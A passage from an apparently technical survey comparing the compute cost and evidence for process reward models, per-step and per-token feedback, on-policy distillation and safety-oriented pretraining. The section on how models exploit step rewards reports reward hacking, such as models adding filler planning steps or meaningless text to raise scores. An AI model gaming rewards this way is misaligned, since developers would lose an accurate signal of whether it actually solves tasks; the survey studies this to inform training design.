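They also reduced the number of labels needed by choosing which solutions to label. The reward model learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake, so they preferred convincing wrong ones, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In the small-scale experiments, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. At that rate, 800,000 chosen labels would be as useful as about 2.1 million random ones, though the team did not measure the ratio with human labels. The method needs less human labour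 but more compute, because a model had to write and score 1,000 solutions per problem to select at most 200.

### Labels from sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human labellers. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A language model continues the solution from each step several times, and a program labels the step by counting how many continuations end in the known answer.

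In the pencil example, perhaps seven of eight continuations after step 1 reach 11. After step 2, only one of eight does, because it corrects the subtraction error. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, so step 1 gets 0.875 and step 2 gets 0.125. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so both steps get 1, and step 2 counts as correct even though it is wrong.

Sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled correct. If each continuation has a 5% chance of recovering from the wrong step, at least one recovers 19% of the time with four continuations and 34% of the time with eight. On difficult problems, correct steps are also often labelled wrong. If a continuation from a correct step reaches the right answer only 10% of the time, all eight fail 43% of the time and the step gets a 0.

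Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time, and accuracy fell with more continuations. The accuracy of their training labels is less certain, because the check used grade-school problems and a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model made the training labels, with eight continuations per step.

The labels were still good enough to improve language models. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, giving the reward either at the end of each solution or after every step.

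| Model and test | Before PPO | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA 2, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards increased the gain from PPO by about half, adding 1 to 2.5 percentage points. However, the comparison does not control for compute, and the step labels required far more of it.

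The process reward model also worked better for choosing among 256 solutions than one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and its solutions coming from models like the ones they tested, whereas the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4. In the experiments on images and factual text, feedback also worked best on a model's own answers.

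### Thirty-six solutions per label set

The compute for these labels follows from the length of the continuations. Suppose a solution has K steps of equal length and the program samples n continuations after each. A continuation from step t has to write only the remaining K − t steps, so the extra generation, measured in full solutions, is

n · Σ (K − t)/K = n(K − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over all K steps. With 10 steps and 8 continuations, this is 8 × 4.5 = 36. The last step adds nothing because the solution already has its final answer.

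At an assumed 10 steps and 200 tokens per solution, automatically labelling the roughly 440,000 solutions in *Math-Shepherd* would require generating as much text as 16 million full solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP for this, or 0.006% of the compute for pre-training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The labelling would take about 400 A100-hours at 10% utilisation, or $600 at $1.50 an hour. People would need about 6,100 hours to label the 4.4 million steps, even at five seconds each. Wang and colleagues list the computing demands of their method as a limitation but still expect it to cost far less than human labels.

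With outcome feedback, writing a solution and training a reward model on it takes 8N operations per token. The continuations add 72N, for a total of 80N, ten times as much. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 38.8 for its own version. The ratio varies between datasets because it depends on the number of steps and continuations.

Sampling is much less practical for long reasoning chains, because doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the compute needed to label it. A chain of 100 steps needs 8 × 99/2 = 396 extra solutions, each ten times as long as those for a 10-step chain if the steps are the same size.

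Developers normally produce the labels once. The process reward model then scores every step in a single pass, using the same 2N per token as an ordinary reward model. Sampling continuations for every rollout during reinforcement learning would raise GRPO's compute from 10N to 82N per token for 10-step solutions.

### Searching for the first error

A program that only needs to find the first wrong step doesn't have to test every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary search. The program starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and samples continuations from the middle. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first error must be in the second half. If none does, the first error is probably in the first half. The program then tests the middle of that half, and repeats this until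 one step remains.

The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table assumes eight continuations per test and an error equally likely to be in any step.

| Source of step labels | Extra solutions, 10 steps | Extra solutions, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations from every step | 36 | 396 |
| Binary search for the first error | About 13 | About 27 |
| Scores learned from outcomes alone | 0 | 0 |

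Luo and colleagues also keep the sampled continuations and search them for errors, so little of the generated text is wasted. They collected 1.5 million step labels this way. With the resulting reward model and a weighted vote, Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, but part of that rise comes from voting over many solutions.

A better starting point can shorten the search for the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that, in 22,000 wrong solutions, the position of the first error depended strongly on the problem's difficulty. Its program uses the difficulty to choose where to start, and in one example finds the error in two tests instead of three.

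Binary search works only if the model does not recover from a wrong step. Current reasoning models often try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, so a continuation may well succeed after an error. When it does, the search moves to the second half and labels the wrong step as correct.

### Process rewards without step labels

Yuan and colleagues avoid the search. They train an outcome reward model on right and wrong solutions, but define its score as the implied reward in DPO, which is a sum of token rewards. The sum through step t is the score of the partial solution, and the reward for the step is the change in that score.

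They prove that the partial score has a precise meaning. If r is the final score, it equals

q_t = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average is over all continuations that the reference model might write after step t. This value always lies between the average final score and the highest one. If half of the continuations would score 1 and half 0, and β is 1, the partial score is 0.62. The soft labels in *Math-Shepherd* estimate the average, and the hard labels estimate the maximum, but both need sampling. Here, two passes over the existing text are enough.

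The proof establishes that partial scores agree with the model's own final score. It doesn't establish that the final score is right, because the equation holds for any pair of language models, including untrained ones.

The team trained reward models on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then used them to choose the best of 64 solutions. The implicit reward model outperformed their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve it further. The team could also leave out the reference model when scoring, with little or no loss in performance, if they started from a model that already had preference training.

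Finding errors is a harder test than choosing between finished solutions. Nikulkov reports a ProcessBench score of 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels, compared with 43.2 for DPO-implied rewards. *FreePRM* (2025) lists the original *Math-Shepherd* reward model at 31.5, while a general 32-billion-parameter model without such training scored 49.3. *Math-Shepherd*'s older base model explains part of its lower score, so these results are a better guide to which reward model to use than to which labels are best.

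### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems. First, it is hard to define a single step outside narrow domains. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the language model learns to score well without solving problems better. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

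DeepSeek still considers process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. It concluded only that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the added compute, and it says its failures do not prove the approach unworkable. Its account of the failed attempts contains no measurements. The strongest evidence for its conclusion is that its finished model, trained without process rewards, solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

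Whether feedback on each step takes too much compute depends on how the developer labels the steps. Scoring each step with a reward model as large as the language model raises GRPO's compute from 10N to 12N per token. If the developer also relabels 1% of the rollouts to keep the reward model up to date, and each rollout has 100 steps, sampling from every step adds another 7.9N, nearly doubling the original total. Using binary search instead adds only about 0.5N. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging takes even more compute, as *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) acknowledges.

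There is independent evidence that reward models go out of date. Before PPO, choosing among Mistral's solutions with the *Math-Shepherd* reward model scored 37.3% on MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the majority vote scored higher, 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was no longer strong enough to judge the improved language model.

Some newer methods keep the reward model up to date without step labels. In PRIME, which *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, an implicit process reward model keeps learning from the outcomes of new rollouts. Those outcomes are available anyway, so the updates add training compute but no labelling. Implicit rewards also work on single tokens, so there is no need to define a step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge solutions by reasoning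 about them and rewards it only for predicting the outcome correctly. It argues that checking the steps carefully makes a correct prediction more likely, so the reward also strengthens the checking.

### How models exploit step rewards

*Stop Summation* (2025) documents the reward hacking and traces much of it to the usual practice of adding up step rewards. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the total is 2.0. Adding five harmless planning steps at 0.9 each would raise it to 6.5 without fixing the weak step. In the experiments, the model learned to produce more thinking steps and fewer solving steps.

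The proposed remedy is to judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step. In the example, the minimum score stays at 0.2 no matter how many planning steps the model adds, and rises only if the model improves the weak step. Wang et al. and Yuan et al. had already used the minimum to rank finished solutions.

Two other failures had different causes. With one method of calculating the advantage baseline, the model learned to put its whole answer into a single, extremely long step, which defeats the purpose of step feedback. In the other failure, the model wrote meaningless text with no solution. The reward model processes text from left to right, and it scored the opening highly because its score could not take into account that nothing useful followed.

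To prevent such failures, *Stop Summation* adds a verifiable reward for the correct final answer. Training still collapsed at step 365, with a sharp drop in accuracy, when the team doubled the weight of the process rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against making a process reward model the main source of reward, and uses a verifier to control when step-level feedback applies. Both papers accept much of DeepSeek's objection, because their methods keep an outcome check alongside the step rewards.

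*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program. Each kind of step has declared input and output types, and the program checks whether the step matches them. This takes almost no compute, needs no labels and leaves no reward model to exploit. But it works only when the model builds its solution from these predefined steps, and it may miss errors in content. In the pencil example, a check of the type alone would accept both 36 and 33, since both are whole numbers.

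### Rewards for each turn of an agent

Defining a step, one of DeepSeek's problems, is easier with agents. A model that searches the web or edits code works in turns, each ending in an action, so each turn can be treated as a step. Judging these steps is harder than in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and that developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A search that finds nothing, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out.

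The same calculation applies to estimating turn rewards by sampling. For a task with 50 turns of equal length and eight continuations after every turn except the last, labelling one run takes as much generation as 8 × 49/2 = 196 complete runs. Each continuation must also start with the files, websites or programs exactly as they were at that turn, so the system has to save and restore the environment at 49 points. The language model's FLOP count doesn't include this work, and some actions can't be repeated safely outside a simulation.

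Binary search would reduce the 196 runs to about 23, but it assumes that one early mistake ruins the task. That may be true if an agent deletes the wrong file, but an agent can often recover from a failed command. A reward model trained to score each turn avoids sampling on every run, but it needs labelled runs first and may become outdated as the agent improves.

Turn rewards can still save compute if the agent learns from fewer runs. They raise training compute from 10N to 12N per token, so training has to reach the same accuracy with at least 17% fewer tokens to avoid using more compute overall. If the developer also labels 1% of the runs by sampling after every turn, the total is about 15.9N per token, and training has to use at least 37% fewer tokens. The thresholds would usually be lower in GPU-hours, because scoring a finished run uses chips more efficiently than generating one, but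 time spent running the environments for the extra continuations could raise them.

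## Learning per unit of compute, from single rewards to per-token feedback

Like turn rewards, any finer feedback saves compute only if the model learns enough extra from it, so the relevant measure is learning per FLOP. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that a single reward can carry thousands to millions of times less information than ordinary text prediction. Developers who replaced single rewards with feedback on every token measured compute savings of about 10 to 100 times, but only where another model already existed to supply that feedback.

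### One bit per answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how many bits of information a model receives in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely outcomes. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training.

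A pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit, no matter how long the answer is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A pass/fail reward carries an average of one bit of information per attempt at a 50% success rate, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. A model therefore learns little per attempt from tasks that are very easy or very hard for it.

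Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so a single reward provides less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. Longer tasks lower the figure further. The evaluation organisation METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output. If so, training on such tasks would provide less than one bit per million generated tokens.

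Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on long tasks provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. If pre-training takes 6N FLOP per token and GRPO with a verifiable reward takes 10N, the gap would be a factor of about 50,000 for 10,000-token answers and about 5 million for million-token answers.

To check the 3-bit estimate, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it trained on about 10^13 tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. This result only weakly supports the estimate, because a model may not fill its storage with useful information, and storing each parameter in two bytes would reduce the result to 1.6 bits.

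### Why a few bits can go a long way

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a solution worked, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Experiments by Khatri and colleagues show how large the difference in value can be. In most of their runs, the average reward rose rapidly during roughly the first 1,000 updates. With 768 answers per update, the rewards supplied at most 768,000 bits, or 96 kilobytes. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would supply 5.6 terabytes, nearly 60 million times as much. So little information can raise the average reward quickly because the model already has many ways of approaching a problem, and the rewards only have to favour the ones that work.

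Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a related explanation. The company, which sells a service for training models, argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on search and little on updating the model. During search, the model tries small variations on its existing strategies until it happens on a better one.

A single reward also doesn't show which part of a long answer mattered, but an average over many answers can. Suppose an early choice in a solution raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. With 100 answers that make the choice and 100 that don't, the measured difference has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance can easily hide the effect. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 2.2 points and the effect is clear. Ord's limit still applies, since it takes 2,000 rewards to measure this one choice well. But the same 2,000 answers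 contain many other choices, and the model can learn about all of them at once.

The rewards also apply to the model's own answers. A model trained only on other people's text, or on a stronger model's solutions, has few examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to. After an early mistake, it continues from text unlike its training data and can make more. Training on a model's own answers was also more effective in the experiments on images and factual text, which a count of bits wouldn't predict.

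Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information appears as a lack of breadth. A result from Cheng and colleagues fits this: when they trained a model only on very hard mathematics problems, it became substantially worse at easier ones, and mixing in some easier problems largely prevented the decline.

People replying to Ord have also pointed out that a constant gap in information wouldn't make returns diminish any faster. If reinforcement learning always received one 50,000th as much information per FLOP, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep its slope. The slope does change if answers get longer during training. If the average answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, 100 times as much compute allows only about 10 times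 as many updates.

The information limit suggests that finer feedback should help, but it predicts the size of the benefit poorly. If a checker judges 20 claims in an answer, separate verdicts carry up to 20 bits, whereas their sum has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, applying the same judgements to individual claims made the gain in accuracy 2.3 times as large for one model and 5.9 times as large for the other. The 4.5-fold difference in bits is at least of the same order. But Chen, Asai and colleagues got better results from a pass/fail reward than from a graded one that could carry more information.

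### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured returns directly. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with verifiable answers. Every 100 updates, the model attempted 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, 16 times each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

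C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose the pass rate starts at 25%, the ceiling is 65%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The model reaches 45% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 57% after 8,000, 63% after 16,000 and 64% after 32,000. The last doubling uses half of the total compute and adds less than two percentage points.

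The largest run with the 8-billion-parameter model took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half and had a pass-rate ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pre-training results, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% from the same data.

The run was also large compared with pre-training. If a GB200 chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and pre-training achieves 30% utilisation, pre-training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 267,000 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning used more than a third as many. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours on slower H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

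Fitting a curve helps separate changes that raise a model's performance ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. The team first tested individual changes to a simple baseline, using about 4,000 GPU-hours for each. They then combined the best options into a method called ScaleRL and removed one option at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
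|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer of the baseline | From 52% to 61% | Not the main effect |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Almost none | Small |

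PPO and GRPO ignore a token in an update once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the token was generated. ScaleRL uses a loss function that instead caps the token's weight and keeps it in the update, which raised the performance ceiling compared with the baseline.

Small batches and short answers gave quicker early gains but worse final results, so a team that compares methods only on short runs may choose the wrong one. The compute saving from the larger model doesn't include the extra compute needed to pre-train it.

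The distinction between ceiling and speed is less clear in practice than in the formula. More precise arithmetic raised the baseline's ceiling by nine points but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Most options also made little difference when the team removed them from ScaleRL. The ceiling depends on the whole method, the model and the problems, and it differed by up to about 0.02 across three identical runs.

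All of these experiments used one reward per answer, and Khatri and colleagues list dense rewards as future work. In their terms, finer feedback could raise A, raise B or lower C_mid. If C_mid were halved in the example, the model would reach 63% after 8,000 GPU-hours instead of 16,000, but it would still level off at 65%. Most published comparisons of dense and sparse rewards are too short to distinguish such a speed-up from a higher ceiling.

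### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200-hours to find the best way to split a fixed compute budget between prompts, answers per prompt and updates. They tried between 8 and 2,048 answers per prompt, fitted a curve of pass rate against compute for each setting, and noted which curve was highest at each budget.

On problems that Qwen2.5-7B initially solved 30–60% of the time, small groups of answers per prompt gave quick gains that then stalled. Larger groups did better with more compute, up to 512 answers per prompt. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size stopped growing at 256. Varying the number of prompts per batch changed the pass rate by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying the number of answers per prompt.

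In theory, training on a single problem works better with many updates that each use few answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite result to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Larger groups of answers spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

The model solved each problem in the hard set at most about 6% of the time. At a 3% success rate, all the answers in a group of eight fail 78% of the time, compared with 14% for a group of 64. Larger groups therefore helped the model solve problems it had never solved before, whereas on the easier set they mainly made it more reliable. Yet the best group size for the average pass rate was smaller on the hard set, because with very large groups much of the compute went to problems the model still couldn't solve.

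Khatri and colleagues found that the split hardly mattered, but they varied answers per prompt only from 8 to 32 and kept the batch size fixed. This is compatible with the large effects Cheng and colleagues found, which came from a much wider range. They also counted answers instead of tokens in their main analysis, though they report similar rules with tokens.

When every answer in a group fails, the group adds nothing to a GRPO update. Finer feedback helps most in these groups because it can still separate the correct parts of a failed answer from the faulty ones.

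### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation provides feedback at the finest granularity, because the teacher's probabilities give every token of the student's answer its own score. Thinking Machines Lab uses the loss

loss(token) = log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token).

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, this loss is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are identical. The negative of the loss serves as the token's advantage, so the rest of the reinforcement learning program can stay the same.

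In the earlier pencil problem, suppose the student writes 48 − 15 = 36, giving "36" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher would have given it 0.01. The loss for that token is log(0.6 / 0.01), or about 4.1. The student then writes 36 / 3 = 12. Both models give "12" a very high probability after "36 / 3", so its loss is close to zero, even though the final answer is wrong. Thinking Machines Lab observed this pattern in a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but the wrong final answer received almost no penalty.

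The feedback measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. A student that writes "remaining" where the teacher would more likely write "left" may get a penalty for a harmless choice. If the teacher confidently states a false claim, the student learns to state it too.

A teacher with T parameters takes 2T FLOP per token for its pass, and a student with N parameters takes 8N to generate the answer and train on it. The total of 8N + 2T comes to 10N if both models are the same size, which equals the cost of GRPO with a verifiable reward and a reference model. For a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the total is 16N, split equally between the two. This is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's figures for such a pair, which are 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP for the teacher and 8.2 × 10^19 for the student.

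The teacher adds less time than you would expect from its FLOP count, because it scores text the student has already written instead of generating its own. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that each update took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher and 1,043 seconds, only 20% longer, with three scoring models totaling 16 billion parameters. The teacher can also score an answer before the student finishes it, so training can use shorter texts.

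A single token gives a noisy estimate of how far apart the teacher and student models are. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a paper on the method's failures, calls the estimate surprisingly brittle on long tasks. One remedy, available in the Miles training system, is for the teacher to score several of the student's candidate tokens at each position as well as the one the student wrote (LMSYS, 2026).

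### Measured savings

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the most direct comparison with reinforcement learning in a released model. The team applied both methods to the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's stored answers. In this comparison, they trained only on mathematics and code.

| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
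|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. The Qwen team also reports that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, increased the number of problems the student could solve at least once in 64 attempts. There is little evidence for that claim, because each AIME has only 30 problems and the increases from 90.0% to 93.3% and from 83.3% to 86.7% each amount to one extra problem.

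Later work by Thinking Machines Lab partly confirmed Qwen's result. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 stored solutions, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this work as independent confirmation, which is only partly right because the company relied on the Qwen team's figure for the cost of reinforcement learning.

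That experiment compares distillation with further supervised fine-tuning. Extrapolating the fine-tuning trend suggested that the model would need about 2 million stored solutions to reach 70%. Distillation took 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about a ninth of the estimated compute for training on the extra solutions, or a thirtieth if the teacher also had to write them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation. Distillation used about 0.01% of the compute needed to pre-train an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's pre-training data.

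In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 70 updates, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates. Because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

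Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density. The teacher had already found the strategies that work, so the student didn't have to search for them or learn from sparse rewards. A controlled test would give one student the teacher's score for each token and another the sum of those scores over the whole answer. The ratios are also far below what a count of bits would allow. Based on the FLOP count, the student's answers in the 150-update run averaged about 4,000 tokens, so each answer received thousands of scores instead of a single reward.

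Dense feedback also lets a model learn more from each prompt. Thinking Machines Lab distilled from the same kind of teacher using 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem, and the student roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model trained repeatedly on one problem often just memorizes the answer.

### The cost of the teacher

The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher. In the second Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the first model to acquire the skill needed the whole reinforcement learning run. Distilling the skill into one copy added 1–2% to that compute, so the two steps together took slightly more than reinforcement learning alone. Distillation saves compute only once a second model needs the same skill.

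The Qwen team distilled six smaller models from its two largest. If each smaller model would have taken 17,920 GPU-hours to train with reinforcement learning and took 1,800 with distillation, distillation saved about 97,000 GPU-hours in total. It therefore used less compute overall if the teachers' extra training took less than that. For a company that sells the large models anyway, using them as teachers adds effectively no training compute. The same team reused the approach for its smaller vision-language models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

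A small teacher can reduce the compute needed. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, and combines the difference with the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model to form a stand-in teacher. The compute-intensive reinforcement learning runs on a model half the size, which halves the FLOP per token.

Sometimes the teacher already exists, as an earlier version of the model being trained. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought it back to 83%, while the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. This may be the most useful case for alignment, since fine-tuning for a new purpose can weaken behaviour that took a lot of feedback to produce. The experiment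 tested instruction following, though, and neither it nor the Qwen team's comparison measured hallucination rates.

### Many teachers, one student

DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine the specialist models it had trained for V4. The student's loss is a weighted sum of its divergences from the experts:

loss = Σ_i w_i · KL(π_student ‖ π_expert i).

The student is meant to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics problems and the coding expert on programming tasks. The compute is the usual 10N per token if one expert of the student's size scores each answer, and would be 28N if ten such experts all scored every answer.

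*DeepSeek-V4* describes comparing the student's and teacher's predictions over the whole vocabulary at every position. DeepSeek says this makes training more stable and transfers the experts' knowledge more faithfully. But the teacher's predictions take a lot of space to store. If the vocabulary has 130,000 tokens and each value takes two bytes, they need 260 kilobytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token answer.

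DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last layer and recalculates the predictions from it when needed, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). At an assumed width of 7,000 values, the stored output takes 14 kilobytes per token. To avoid keeping more than ten large teacher models in memory at the same time, the system also sorts the answers by teacher and loads each teacher's parameters only when it needs them.

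Training the teachers probably accounts for most of the compute. If training each of ten teachers takes one unit and distillation takes a tenth of a unit, as the Qwen ratio would suggest, merging them into one model adds 1% to the compute used to train them.

### A model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation tries to avoid needing a separate teacher by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees extra information, such as the correct solution or a written comment on the student's attempt. In the pencil problem, the comment might be "check the subtraction in step 2". With that comment in its prompt, the teacher should give "36" a lower probability and "33" a higher one than the student does. The difference between their probabilities becomes feedback for each token, and training on it teaches the model to avoid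 the mistake without the comment.

The method converts one short comment into a signal for the whole answer, and takes about as much compute as GRPO with a verifiable reward. If the answer has 200 tokens and the comment 100, the teacher's pass takes 3N per answer token instead of 2N, for a total of 11N. This total excludes producing the comment. An error message from a failed program takes almost no compute, but a comment on a factual answer may need the same document searches and claim checks as any other factuality reward.

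*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says self-distillation needs 7 to 10 times fewer updates than GRPO and 50 to 100 times less compute. These figures match those from the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. The teacher in that experiment had been through a full reinforcement learning run, and a model given only a hint may be a much weaker teacher. If it can't use the hint, its probabilities hardly change and the student learns almost nothing. If it misreads the hint, the error affects every token it scores.

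## Costs compared with other ways of aligning a model

Fine-grained rewards and distillation use compute once, after pre-training, and do not change the compute needed for each later answer. Developers can also act earlier by changing the text a model learns from, which means processing up to trillions of tokens. They can also act later by choosing among the model's answers or checking them, which adds compute to every answer a user requests.

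### Tags and safer text in pre-training

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn preferences from the start of pre-training. A classifier rated every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of text for toxicity, and a program put a "good" or "bad" tag before each one. The model learned to predict both the text and the tags. When the model is used, the prompt begins with the "good" tag, so the model writes the kind of text that followed that tag in training.

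The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and its general abilities stayed about the same. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

Tagging from the start also did better than adding tags later. On a test of leaking personal information, where lower is better, the model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in only the last half, and 0.0023 with tags in only the last tenth. But the models had only 124 million parameters, and the comparison left out reinforcement learning because the team could not get competitive results from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tags work better than modern preference training.

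In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text rated for harmfulness. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety fine-tuning and then ordinary training on maths problems.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of milder harmful text | 33.6% |
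| The same, plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags in harmful text | About 8% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it then had no examples of how to respond to such material. When the team added the warning tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded. All the models had looked almost perfectly safe before the maths training, so a test straight after safety fine-tuning would not have shown the difference.

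Training on text about AI can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### Filtering documents or tokens

Filtering training data limits what a model knows instead of teaching it how to behave. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering as a way to keep a 6.9-billion-parameter model from learning biology that could help someone make weapons. A keyword search cleared more than 91% of the documents, leaving the rest for a small classifier to check. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of later training on the removed subject, over ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards withstood, with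 no loss of unrelated abilities.

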